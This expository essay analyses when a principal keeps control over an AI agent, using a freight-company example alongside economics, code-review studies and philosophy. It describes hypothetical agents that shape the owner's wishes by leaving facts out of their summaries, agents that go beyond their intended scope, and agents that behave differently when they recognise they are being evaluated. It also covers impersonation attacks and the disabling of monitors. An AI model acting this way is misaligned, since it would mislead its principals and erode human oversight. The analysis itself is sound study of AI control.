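Aghion and Tirole list other things that give a subordinate real authority. One is overload, because a boss with more subordinates can give less attention to each. Another is urgency. In their example, a product will soon be obsolete, so each week the boss spends studying the proposal is a week of lost sales. The less time there is, the sooner she gives up and approves. In the freight business, a carrier's price might hold for ninety seconds, and the owner would lose most of her cheap offers if she insisted on seeing them first.

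An uninformed principal can still benefit from her right to refuse. Suppose one of the projects the agent could recommend would leave her worse off than doing nothing, and he can prove what each project is worth. Aghion and Tirole point out that she can then withhold approval until he shows that he isn't proposing that one. For example, the owner could refuse every lease that came without a cash-flow forecast, even if she didn't know what other leases were available, but this works only if she can verify the forecast.

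### When one of the deciders is an AI system

Aghion and Tirole were writing about people. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) add an AI system to the model on the principal's side. It learns the payoffs with probability E, without effort, and when it does, it can pick the principal's favourite project. The agent with his own interests is a human, such as a truck driver who would like to route through a friend's town for lunch. The principal has to decide whether the AI or the human gets the final say.

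Giving the AI the right to decide makes the human investigate less, which Athey and colleagues describe as falling asleep at the wheel. He investigates in order to get his way, and he will seldom get it if the AI usually decides. Under the simple effort cost they use for illustration, he learns the payoffs with probability 1 − E, where E is the probability that the AI is informed. If the AI is informed 90% of the time, he is informed only 10% of the time.

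A mediocre AI can therefore be worse than none. Suppose that the human's congruence with the principal is 0.9. Without an AI, he always investigates and she gets 0.9B. She then gives the final say to an AI that is informed 40% of the time. In the other 60% of cases she depends on the human, who now learns the payoffs only 60% of the time. She gets 0.4B + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9B, or about 0.72B. On these assumptions, the AI would have to be informed about 89% of the time to leave her as well off as she was without it.

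If the human has the final say, he works harder to learn the payoffs, but perhaps not hard enough. Suppose the AI is informed 90% of the time and its recommendation is worth 80% as much to him as his own favourite. He then learns the payoffs only 28% of the time. In most other cases he accepts the AI's recommendation, so the AI settles about 65% of the decisions without any formal authority. Athey and colleagues find cases in which the principal would want an AI whose advice the human particularly dislikes, because the human would work harder to avoid taking it.

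The human in this story is like a dispatcher whom the freight owner pays to approve her agent's larger orders. If the agent is usually right, the dispatcher gains little from studying an order before signing it. His signature is then weaker evidence of who chose the trailers than the owner might think.

### Where the model fits AI agents badly

Aghion and Tirole's main reason for leaving a subordinate alone is that he investigates less when his boss is likely to overrule him, because he gains less from investigating. An AI agent does not collect fewer quotes today because the owner rejected its choice yesterday, unless its developers have trained it to. How often it is informed depends on its capability, the data it can reach and how much computing the owner pays for. She can therefore check its work without reducing its effort, which is a reason to check AI agents more than people. Overload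 and urgency are still reasons to check less, since they come from her own shortage of time.

Congruence is also harder to judge. Aghion and Tirole treat it as a fixed number, though they note that a principal might raise it through recruitment, training or rules. The freight owner can write rules for her agent, but its developers trained it. Congruence is also only an average. An agent could choose fuel almost exactly as she would and still choose terribly in a regional trailer shortage, which its training may never have covered. If shortages are rare, those choices would barely lower the average.

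The biggest difference is where the principal gets her information. In the basic model she investigates for herself, and the agent has no influence over how easily she learns. The freight owner learns about the day's deals from a summary the agent wrote. If the agent left out that ten trailers would have been enough, she won't find out by reading the summary more carefully.

Aghion and Tirole consider an agent who can make the principal's investigation easier by sharing what he knows. He compares what he would get if she were informed and chose for herself with what he can expect from getting his own way. The more often he is informed, the more he has to lose by helping her. An agent who knows the payoffs 98% of the time would share only if her favourite project were worth at least 98% as much to him as his own. This reasoning assumes that the agent wants to get his own way, which may not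 be true of software. But even an agent with no interests of its own decides what the owner sees when it summarises 3,000 deals, because the summary has to leave out nearly everything.

### Why a sensible person may stop checking

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task himself, hand it to an AI system and check the result, or hand it over without checking. Even though the worker is perfectly rational and knows how good the AI is, he may stop checking, because checking takes him effort while his employer bears much of the harm from a mistake.

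They illustrate this with numbers. Suppose the worker is a dispatcher who gains 8 points if a job succeeds and loses 6 if it fails. He succeeds 75% of the time on his own, and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. Doing the job himself is worth 4.5 points to him, or 2.5 after subtracting, say, 2 points for his effort. Handing it to the AI without checking its work is worth 3.1, so he hands it over. His employer gains 14 points from a success, loses 12 from a failure, and bears a small share of the points lost to his effort. The employer's benefit falls from 6.9 points to 4.9 as a result.

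The dispatcher could check the AI's work, and he would if he were good at spotting its mistakes. If he caught half of them and redid those jobs himself, the success rate would rise to about 78%, which is better than either of them manages alone. But if he is bad at spotting mistakes, checking isn't worth the effort to him.

Huang and colleagues also find that such a worker changes his behavior abruptly. This dispatcher would do every job by hand if he lost 1.3 points by doing the job himself, but would hand over every one if he lost 1.5. An employer who watched for a gradual decline in care might see no sign of trouble before the change. The worker is imagined, so these results don't establish how often real workers behave this way.

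### What happens when output outgrows review

Software companies provide some of the best evidence on real approvers because they keep a record of each approval. A programmer who wants to change a program submits the proposed changes in a pull request, and a colleague usually reviews them before they become part of the program. This is close to Aghion and Tirole's arrangement, in which one party proposes and another has the right to refuse.

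*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' output within a year by using AI. The average active developer submitted about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 by April 2026. By then the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as the work of AI.

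The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests to review as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. As human review declined, the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical human reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

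A reviewer who approves code without comment may have read it closely and found nothing wrong. But people with twice as much to review probably gave each item less attention, which means a lower E in Aghion and Tirole's model.

Reviewers having too much code of every kind to review seems to explain this better than misplaced trust in AI. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI work were about as likely as the others to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance.

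The quality of the code doesn't seem to have collapsed. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were not noticeably more likely to need a quick repair. These results don't prove that the humans were still in control, because they would also be likely if the humans had stopped deciding and the AI's choices mostly suited the company, as in the case where the owner decides almost nothing and gets 0.93B. He and colleagues add that their measures miss outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. They studied only one company, which was keen on AI and put no limit on spending, and its developers chose when to start using the tools.

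There are signs of the same pattern elsewhere. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, compared pull requests from early 2024 with those from late 2025 to mid-2026 at 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. Among changes that humans reviewed, comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the early-2024 level for those with traces of AI use and to 46% for those without. Some of the second group was probably AI work too, since much AI use leaves no trace. Comments per line is a crude measure of attention, because it also falls if people submit longer changes with more routine code.

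The share of changes that got any human review was steadier, staying at about 80% for work without signs of AI. It was typically 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted work, but that gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted the figures by contributor. Review was much rarer for accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of changes in a quarter. Humans reviewed about half of those accounts' changes in early 2024 but later fewer than 30%, or about 40% counting only projects active throughout.

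Other studies of open-source software have mixed results. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people produced with AI closed without any explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from AI agents went through faster on average than human ones, but those from four of the five agents drew more comments. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier reports that projects accept AI-written pull requests less often than human ones, which suggests that reviewers don't approve everything. In its own analysis of 40,214 pull requests, the submitter's characteristics best predicted whether a project accepted a change, whether a human or an AI had written it. Reviewers may be judging quality by the submitter, much as an uninformed principal approves a proposal because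 she trusts the agent who made it.

These studies show that human review has become less thorough where AI has greatly increased output, but not that it has become a formality. They also measure E only indirectly, by counting reviews and comments. Bodkin and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which independent auditors choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If a quarter of the work would fail this test, auditing 17 randomly chosen pieces would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. They designed the test for AI companies, where staff may already be losing touch with the details. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore".

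The freight owner could do something similar with her dispatcher. She might pick a few of the orders he approved last week and ask him what the alternatives were. If he can't name any, he was probably not the one who decided.

### Who decides what the approver gets to choose from

Even an attentive approver can only choose among the options that reach her. Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that when an AI system proposes the options and frames their trade-offs, it can acquire real authority even though managers keep the right to sign off. If the freight agent shows the owner three ways to cover her frozen loads, and all three involve long leases, she can study them carefully and still end up with a long lease.

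Park's experiments test how far a company can change what such a system recommends. They use 20 business dilemmas with two options each. In one, contamination in a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can keep producing and monitor it or stop and find the source. Park put each dilemma to several language models 50 times in neutral terms. He then added pressure towards the riskier or more profitable option, for example by saying the company would soon go bankrupt without savings.

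The clearest comparison is between two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, from before and after the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and respect its developer's values. Park looked at cases in which the model had at first leaned towards the more cautious or ethical option. Under pressure, the earlier version switched in 20 of 30 such cases (about 67%) and the later version in 5 of 57 (about 9%). Two commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, switched in 25% and 2% of cases respectively.

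The training also changed whose interests the model put first. When Park asked the earlier Llama version to rank the people affected by a business decision, it put shareholders first 69% of the time. The later version did so 28% of the time. It most often put customers first, doing so 42% of the time, compared with 8% for the earlier version.

Park tested only models, so his results don't show how often a manager ends up with a decision she would have rejected if she had seen more options. She may also want a model that won't recommend ignoring rising contamination. The models were fairly small, received short prompts, and had to choose between two fixed answers. A company that wrote detailed instructions might be able to shift their answers further.

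Still, the results make the second view harder to apply. If a vendor's training has largely settled which recommendations a system will make, the vendor made part of the decision before the owner described her problem. Park calls this stacked delegation, because the company delegates its judgement to a system whose limits another company has set. On the second view, then, some control may lie with the AI agent's developer. On the night of the leases, though, the developer knew nothing about the trailers, and the agent picked the number, although the developer had influenced how it would choose.

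### Whether the owner has only lent the decision

One could reply that the agent has real authority only as long as its owner allows, since she let it make the decisions and can take that power back at any time. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy made a similar argument about companies in *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999). They held that formal authority stays with the boss, whatever she has promised, because she can always overturn a subordinate's decision. The subordinate has at most informal authority, which lasts only as long as the boss finds it worth keeping her promise not to interfere.

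A boss has good reason to keep such a promise. If she overrules her purchasing manager whenever she slightly prefers another supplier, he will soon stop looking for suppliers. Aghion and Tirole describe a boss who builds a reputation for stepping in only on important matters. On smaller matters she lets her subordinates' choices stand, even when she knows of an option she would prefer. It would be strange to say that such a boss has lost control, since she sees what they are doing and could change it.

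But Aghion and Tirole distinguish this forbearance, where a boss knows the options and lets the subordinate's choice stand, from rubber-stamping, where the boss doesn't know enough to choose. By that standard, the freight owner did not lend out the decision about the trailers, and her power to reverse that decision could not affect it until she found out.

Reversing an agent's decision also costs something. In a variant of Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent can go ahead without approval, and the principal can review the project later and stop it at a cost. She stops it only if she would lose more by letting it continue than by stopping it. Suppose an agent signs a lease that would cost the owner $5,000 to cancel, and a better lease would save her $3,000. She will keep the lease the agent chose, even though she knows about the choice and disagrees with it.

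When deals are small, the cost of examining them is enough to have the same effect. Suppose an agent makes 3,000 deals a day, each $4 worse than the one its owner would have made, and examining a deal would take $5 worth of her time. It is never worth examining one, so she loses $12,000 a day. She could dismiss the agent, but that would be foolish if it saves her $20,000 a day in other ways. The agent will therefore go on making the decisions, even though she has every right to take them back.

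Decisions handed to AI can also become harder to take back over time. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, argue that as governments cut staff and rely on AI systems, they lose the expertise they would need to do the work themselves. The same could happen to the freight company if the owner let her purchasing staff go and nobody who remained knew the suppliers. Wuttke and colleagues tested a different part of their argument in a British survey experiment. Descriptions of AI making public services more efficient raised people's trust in government but lowered their sense of control. The experiment measured how people feel, so it doesn't show whether governments could in fact take the work back.

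The reply about lending does show that someone can make a decision without controlling who makes later ones. The agent may have controlled how many trailers the company leased, while the owner controlled whether it would lease any more.

A harder case for the second view is an agent whose congruence is close to one. Suppose it decides 96% of the owner's deals and nearly always picks what she would have picked with full information. On this view the agent controls those deals, because it makes the decisions. Yet the owner gets almost exactly what she wants, and many people would say that she controlled the result and was merely spared the work. Whether she was in control may depend on whether the agent's choices would change if she wanted something else, which congruence doesn't measure.

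## The view that a principal controls through an agent that follows her wishes

On the third view, the owner of the freight company can control what her AI agent brings about without making the decisions, watching them or understanding them, provided that, if she had wanted a different outcome, she would have got that one instead. A passenger who tells her driver to take the coast road controls the route in the same way. She may sleep throughout the drive, but if she had wanted the motorway, the driver would have taken it.

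An agent is responsive if the outcome depends on the principal's wishes. Responsiveness differs from congruence, which measures how well the agent's choices suit the wishes she actually has. If she wants the cheapest route on 90 days out of 100, an agent that books the cheapest route every day will satisfy her on those 90 days while ignoring her wishes. Its lack of responsiveness shows only on the other ten days, when she wants something else.

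### Control without steering

Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, distinguishes direct from indirect control. Someone who turns a steering wheel has fairly direct control over where the car goes, while someone with a willing chauffeur has indirect control. Nyholm adds that people often have only indirect control over themselves. A person can't simply decide to be in a good mood, for example, but she can play jazz if she knows it cheers her up.

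Indirect control can be a good substitute for direct control. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio (2014), in *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, argue that people often give up direct control of a task because they have become better at the whole activity. A tennis player who has mastered her swing no longer looks at her racket, so she has more attention for the game.

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio's argument depends on separating control, which is a capacity, from controlling, which is an activity. They imagine a security guard who watches the entrance of a bank all night while thieves break in from underneath. She is controlling the whole time without having any real control. The opposite happens when a university department installs corridor lights that switch themselves on and off. Nobody has to operate the lights, and because lazy or forgetful people can no longer leave them on, the department may have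 more control over its energy use than before. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio also make the weaker claim that handing over the activity need not reduce control, which they think is enough to answer people who fear automation as such.

In *The Control Paradox*, Di Nucci (2020) describes how people often introduce software, robots and AI to improve their control over a task, and then understandably worry that the machines are taking control away from them. Di Nucci also applies the paradox to politics, where people delegate power too.

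The freight company could gain control in this way. Suppose the owner's staff could compare five carriers for each load and the agent can compare 500. If her costs now fall when she asks for lower costs, and her trucks arrive earlier when she asks for punctuality, she has more control over costs and delivery times than before, even though she no longer sees the individual deals. But we should expect this gain only if the agent is good at the job. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio concede that people may automate for other reasons, such as commercial pressure, and an owner who bought an agent because her competitors had one may have gained nothing.

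Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio also set conditions for control. The department controls its lights because its members decided to install them and can reverse the decision at a meeting. If university administrators had imposed the lights and would not listen to the department, its members would have no control over them, even if the lights suited them perfectly. They think military drones need a shut-down button, though the lights don't. A political leader who approved the drones and can't shut them down may be responsible for what they do, but no longer controls them.

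They recommend keeping direct control when a routine that runs without anyone's attention may conflict with a person's wider goals, or when an outsider could take over the routine and use it against her. The freight owner has reason to worry about both. A purchasing routine that works well in a normal week may be ruinous in a shortage, and outsiders have already got AI agents to follow their instructions by posing as someone else.

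### Standing ready to step in

According to the political philosopher Philip Pettit, a person has virtual control over a process when she leaves it alone as long as it goes the way she wants, but stands ready to step in if it doesn't. A cowboy may do nothing all day while his herd ambles along the right trail, but he has virtual control over it because he would ride out and turn any animal that strayed.

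Virtual control requires more than an unused right to intervene. The cowboy has to be able to see the cattle, and his horse has to be faster than they are. By this standard, the freight owner has virtual control over her monthly fuel bill, since she sees the total and can tell the agent to economise. She had no virtual control over the trailer leases, because she did not hear about them before the agent signed.

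If she did control the leases, it must have been because the agent would have signed fewer if she had wanted fewer. The third view therefore covers two different arrangements. A principal with virtual control keeps the outcome in line with her wishes by being ready to act herself, so her control fails if she is slow or badly informed. If she relies on a responsive agent instead, the agent keeps the outcome in line with her wishes even while she sleeps, but her control fails if she has misjudged the agent.

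A principal's control may also fail only in unusual conditions. Nyholm describes control as more or less robust, depending on the range of circumstances in which a person would keep it. A skilled driver stays in control of her car in bad weather or when she is tired, while a less skilled one may need to be rested and on a dry road. An agent that follows its owner's wishes in an ordinary week but ignores them when trailers run short gives her only fragile control.

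Nyholm lists whether a thing tracks a person's "values, wishes, or instructions" as just one of several aspects of control. The others are how well she understands it, whether she can monitor it, how precisely and how often she can intervene, and whether she can change or stop it. A person who has all of these in full, in every circumstance, has as much control as anyone can have. More often people have them in part, and different people have different ones. On this account, if an agent responds to its owner's wishes but she can't follow what it does, she has some control but lacks a good deal of it.

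A supporter of the third view could reply that the other aspects of control matter because they keep the agent following the principal's wishes. She monitors the agent to check whether it still does, and she needs to be able to stop it if it doesn't. If it were certain to follow her wishes in all circumstances, monitoring would add nothing to her control over the outcome. But no principal has that certainty, so in practice she needs some of the other aspects too.

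### Setting goals and achieving them

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly attain and that aren't foregone conclusions, and to achieve them reliably. They don't include power over anything else in the definition. They conclude that control is mainly a matter of being able to do what one wants, because a farmer who can't cook will go hungry however good his harvest is. Wanting the sun to come up doesn't give anyone control of the sunrise, because it would come up anyway. Someone who wins the lottery without cheating wasn't in control of winning either, because he couldn't do it reliably.

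On this view, an entity is whoever sets a goal, and a system is whatever the entity uses to achieve it. An entity may be a person, a company or even a research community, and it can be part of its own system. For example, a teacher is part of the system she uses to get her class through the curriculum. An AI system may also count as an entity if its behavior is sufficiently goal-directed. An entity must meet four requirements to be in control.

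An entity must be able to set goals and reset them, because some attempts will fail and circumstances will change. A retailer may replace a few products to improve its profits, or it may change a much higher-level goal by closing all its shops and selling only online. The freight owner should likewise be able to ask for cheaper fuel or give up refrigerated freight.

The system needs a working control loop, in which it senses what is going on, decides what to do, intervenes, and then senses again to see what changed. A thermostat does this with a thermometer and a heater. The agent can carry out all these steps for each load without the owner. But Chin and colleagues note that a system can also run such a loop over its own parts. The owner manages the agent through a slower loop, and her evening summary is the sensing step, so the whole arrangement suffers if the summary is misleading.

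The system must also have enough variety, the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's term for the range of responses it can make to its surroundings. A heater that copes with mild weather but not with a blizzard lacks variety, and so does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will in fact do, and only the latter counts, so a powerful heater does not help if someone has set it never to run at full power.

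This requirement gives the freight owner a reason to allow the agent a lot of freedom. An agent that may use only three carriers will have just one left if two of them go on strike. But the same freedom let the agent lease every refrigerated trailer within 300 miles. The owner also needs variety of her own to manage the agent, and one new instruction each evening gives her little compared with the agent's 3,000 deals a day.

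Finally, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole and one another. If the agent starts a sub-agent for each region and two of them bid against each other for the same trailers, each may do its own job well while the company pays too much. Chin and colleagues add that goals that fit at first may stop fitting over time, and that a system also causes problems when it pursues a poor substitute for the real goal.

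Their account explains how people could keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems. Their example is a delivery company that chooses routes for its drivers but does not steer the trucks. It sets rules and offers bonuses so that drivers who pursue their own goals also get the parcels delivered on time. The company therefore controls the deliveries even though the drivers control the trucks. Control exists at different levels, and losing it at a lower level does not necessarily mean losing it at a higher one. People might similarly control what AI agents bring about without directing each action.

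People can also lose control of something they care about even though no AI system has gained it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with fake evidence that people have made with AI, which may leave judges unable to do their work.

The comparison with drivers is weaker than it looks, because an AI agent has no obvious use for a bonus. Chin and colleagues also let the context and whoever sets a goal determine what counts as achieving it reliably. An owner could therefore seem to be in control only because she had lowered her standards to match whatever the agent delivered.

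### Changing the owner's wish

A simple test of the third view is to change what the owner wants. Suppose a truckload of frozen fish goes out every day, by a slow route for $900 or a fast one for $1,100. In March the owner wants low costs. In April a supermarket complains about late deliveries, and she decides she would rather pay for speed. Four versions of the agent all book the slow route in March.

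| The agent | What happens in April | Does the outcome follow her wish? |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys her | It books the fast route | Yes |
| Happens to want the same thing | It books the slow route | No |
| Is fixed on her first instruction | It books the slow route | Only the wish she had at the start |
| First persuades her what to want | It talks her back into the slow route and books it | Yes, but only in form |

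On this view, the freight owner controls through an obedient agent as long as her instruction expresses what she wants. Nyholm takes an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in which a passenger in a self-driving car on a highway tells it to stop, and it stops at once and causes a crash. The car followed the instruction exactly, but surely not the passenger's wishes. An agent that obeys the freight owner should therefore also recognise when she has said something she can't have meant.

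More than one person can pass the test at once. If the agent's provider has forbidden it to use carriers with poor safety records, the owner's wish for such a carrier won't change what the agent does, but a change in the provider's policy would. The owner and the provider each control part of the outcome. Chin and colleagues therefore insist on asking who is in control and at what level.

On this view, a principal does not exercise control through an agent whose goals merely happen to match hers. Suppose an agent's developers trained it to spend as little as possible for every customer. In March it takes the cheap route, which is exactly what the owner wants, but it would have taken that route whatever she wanted.

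But how she came to have this agent matters. *Democracy setup and control* (2007), a blog post on Pettit's political philosophy, explains his distinction between deputies, who respond to the will of the people, for instance because they want to win the next election, and proxies, who only indicate it. The members of an assembly chosen by lot are proxies. They have no voters to please, but because they are ordinary people, their decisions are some guide to what the public would decide. Pettit argues that the people can exercise control through proxies too, because of how the assembly was set up.

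By the same argument, the owner could control the route through the thrifty agent if she had chosen it from several products because she wanted thrift, and would have chosen another if she had cared more about speed. The route would then depend on her wishes because they determined which agent she chose. But she has this control only while she can choose again, which she will need to do in April. If the agent merely came with her accounting software, she had no control over the route and was lucky that it suited her.

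The agent fixed on her first instruction would have booked the fast route every day if she had asked for speed at the outset. The outcome therefore depended on what she wanted then, but it does not depend on what she wants in April. Whether she is in control depends on which of the two wishes counts.

### An agent that shapes its principal's wishes

The fourth agent always books the route the owner wants at the time of booking. When she considers the fast route, it tells her that late deliveries seldom lose a customer and that speed would cost another $73,000 a year. It does not mention that the supermarket has threatened to leave, or that its business brings in $300,000 a year in profit. She decides to stay with the slow route, and the agent books it.

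If she had held out for the fast route, the agent would have booked that instead, so it passes the test. But the test assumes that her wish can change independently of the agent, and here it can't, because the agent influences the wish before satisfying it. A harder test would change the facts that would have led her to want something different. When the supermarket complained, she had a good reason to want the fast route, but she still wanted the slow one, and the trucks went on using it.

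An agent can influence the owner's wishes without taking control from her. Every wish has causes, and a human purchasing manager who talks his boss out of a bad idea is doing his job. The owner's control depends on whether the agent would have argued for speed if the facts had favoured speed. An adviser whose case changes with the facts helps her find out what she wants, while one who always argues for the slow route is making the decision and getting her to announce it. An agent that writes most of what she reads about the business, as in the freight company, is better placed than a human manager to make her decisions in this way.

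A principal might not notice being steered towards a decision. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio cite experiments on priming, in which exposure to certain words seems to change how people behave without their realising it or feeling less in control. They add that other researchers have disputed these findings, so they don't rely on them much. Still, a person's feeling that a decision was her own is weak evidence that nobody steered her towards it.

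Chin and colleagues can explain what is wrong with the fourth agent, because they require an entity to be able to set its goals as well as achieve them. As examples of how AI can interfere with this, they mention recommender systems that radicalise social media users and governments that rely on AI recommendations when deciding whether to use force. On their account, the owner can still achieve her goals, but her ability to set them is impaired. They give no measure of how much influence is too much, and one would be hard to find, since any summary the agent writes will influence her to some extent.

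### How the owner could find out

Responsiveness depends on what would have happened if the owner had wanted something else, but she sees only what did happen. In March all four agents produce the same bookings and accounts, so she cannot tell from these whether an agent is responsive. Someone who tries to judge whether Congress controls an agency from the absence of reprimands faces the same difficulty.

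She could test whether the agent responds to her instructions by picking ten of her twenty regions at random and asking for speed only in those. If the agent then began to pay for faster routes in exactly ten regions, the chance that they would be her ten by coincidence is 1 in 184,756. Changing her instructions everywhere and comparing April with March would be weaker evidence, because fuel prices or the weather may have changed too. She should take the delivery times from her customers' records rather than from the summary, which the agent writes.

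But the trial would show only that the agent responds to a modest request in an ordinary month. It might still ignore her in a shortage, or resist an order to close the business it had been running. It might also recognise the trial and behave differently at other times. Chin and colleagues report that Meta's safety framework lists an AI system's awareness of evaluation and monitoring among the capabilities that could contribute to a loss of control.

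An outside auditor could run the same week a hundred times with copies of an AI agent, which is impossible with a human manager. Giving each copy a different instruction and comparing the results would come close to observing directly what would have happened under each instruction. However, the week would be a simulation, and the provider might change the software the following month.

A defender of the third view can fairly say that a person can have control without knowing that she has it. A driver whose brakes work can stop the car even if nobody has tested them for a year. But an owner who has never tried to change what her agent does has little reason to believe that she could.

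### When the principal changes her mind

Some people would say that the owner controlled even the agent that kept following her first instruction, because she chose the instruction and got what she had chosen. People do sometimes bind themselves on purpose, as in Pettit's example of a man who wants to drink less. He gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only 24 hours after he asks for it. The friend who refuses him on Saturday night is acting under his control, even though the man is not getting what he wants at that moment.

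The freight owner might have a similar reason to tell her agent to keep to a spending limit for a week, even if she panics and asks for more. In both cases the person wanted the restriction itself, and it ends soon. An agent that can never take a new instruction is different, unless she meant to give up changing her mind for good. King Midas, whom Nyholm mentions in explaining an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked that everything he touched should turn to gold. He began to starve because his food turned to gold as well. He had chosen what his touch would do, but he had no control over it when he needed to eat.

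It helps to say when a person was in control as well as what she controlled. In March the owner controlled what the fixed agent would do in April, but by April she no longer did. Similarly, if a storm cuts her off from the agent and she changes her mind on the second day, the trucks will still follow the list she wrote before the storm.

### Wishes too vague to follow

Before the trailer shortage, the owner had told the agent only to keep deliveries on time and lower the cost per mile. During the shortage, the agent could have leased ten trailers for a month, forty for three months or every trailer in the region for a year. Each was arguably what she had asked for. If her wish left all three open, something else must have determined which one the agent chose.

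Chin and colleagues think a principal can have control even when her goals are vague. A mathematician may set out to prove a theorem without knowing which one, and a research department can reliably produce new results that nobody specified in advance. Likewise, the owner could control whether her customers got their fish and leave the number of trailers to the agent. This works as long as she cares only about the fish. But renting every trailer in the region for a year might bankrupt her, so she has good reason to care about the trailers too.

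The agent could instead follow wishes that she has never expressed. If she has always avoided commitments longer than three months, it could infer from her past contracts that she wouldn't want a one-year lease. Her caution would then shape the outcome even though she gave no instruction, as it would if a manager who knew her well were acting for her. On many questions, though, she will have no wish until she sees the options, and then her answer may depend on how the agent presents them. So asking her more questions doesn't always make the agent follow her wishes more closely, because the way it asks can also shape them.

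One way to judge the agent's decision on the leases is to ask what she would have said if shown the three options in neutral terms. If she would have been content with any of them, she lost no control over anything she cared about by letting the agent choose. If the one-year leases would have horrified her, and her past contracts made this plain, the agent did not follow her wishes. If they would have horrified her but the agent could not have known this from anything she had said or done, her wishes had no influence on the choice between ten trailers and all of them. In that case she controlled whether the fish got delivered, but the agent decided how much of her company's money to risk on the delivery.

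## The view that control can pass to the AI system

Suppose the freight owner keeps her agent for ten years and gives it more to do each year, until it sets prices, negotiates loans and schedules the drivers. She is still the sole shareholder, and her dividends have never been higher. She then decides to sell the refrigerated trucks, but the agent forecasts that the sale would breach two loan agreements it negotiated and lose the company its largest customer. Nobody left at the company can check the forecast, so she drops the idea, as she has every other big change she has proposed in the past three years.

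On the fourth view, she has kept the title, the office and the money, but the AI system now decides what the company does. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describing a similar predicament. (An x-risk, or existential risk, threatens humanity's survival or long-term future.) An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no adult he can trust. He owns the company throughout, but he has to hire someone to run it until he grows up, and he can't tell from interviews or trial periods which applicants care about his interests and which only seem reasonable.

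The freight owner started out as a competent adult, so anyone who thinks she is now like the child has to explain how that happened. AI Impacts gives one explanation. If AI systems become much better, cheaper or faster than people at making decisions, people will hand most decisions to them wherever those advantages matter. The systems may also be able to manoeuvre their way into making decisions that nobody meant to give them. Once AI systems make most decisions, people no longer control the future.

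### How bad and how lasting the loss must be

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, defines loss of control narrowly, as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This definition excludes many cases in which only the principal has lost control. If the provider can still shut down the freight agent, the situation doesn't count as loss of control, even if the owner can do nothing about it.

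*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition because the definition limits emergency planning to catastrophes. It bases its classification on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". It adds that an irreversible loss need not end in extinction, since people might live on indefinitely but no longer be able to affect the course of the world.

Other definitions are looser. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, quote the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That loss could be temporary. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal goes further and includes a system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended. The agent that leased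 every refrigerated trailer within 300 miles may already have been out of control under the bill's wording, but it was far from out of control under the wording of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, since the owner switched it off the next morning.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found little agreement on how to define loss of control, so they proposed degrees of it instead. They grade an event by its severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and its persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The mildest degree, a deviation, causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction.

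The trailer leases would count as a deviation on this scale. The owner's ten-year decline would not appear on it, because she has been getting richer, and Stix and colleagues used economic impact as a stand-in for both severity and persistence when they placed their 12 scenarios. They leave human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain. The scale can help a government decide which emergencies to prepare for, but it measures damage, and a person can lose control of her affairs without suffering measurable economic damage.

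### Systems that resist and people who stop deciding

In active loss of control, an AI system undermines people's efforts to control it, for instance by hiding what it does or disabling a monitor. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts both as loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concentrates on the active kind. According to the report, active loss of control requires that the system be capable of undermining human control, that it have a propensity to do so, and that people deploy it where it has the opportunity.

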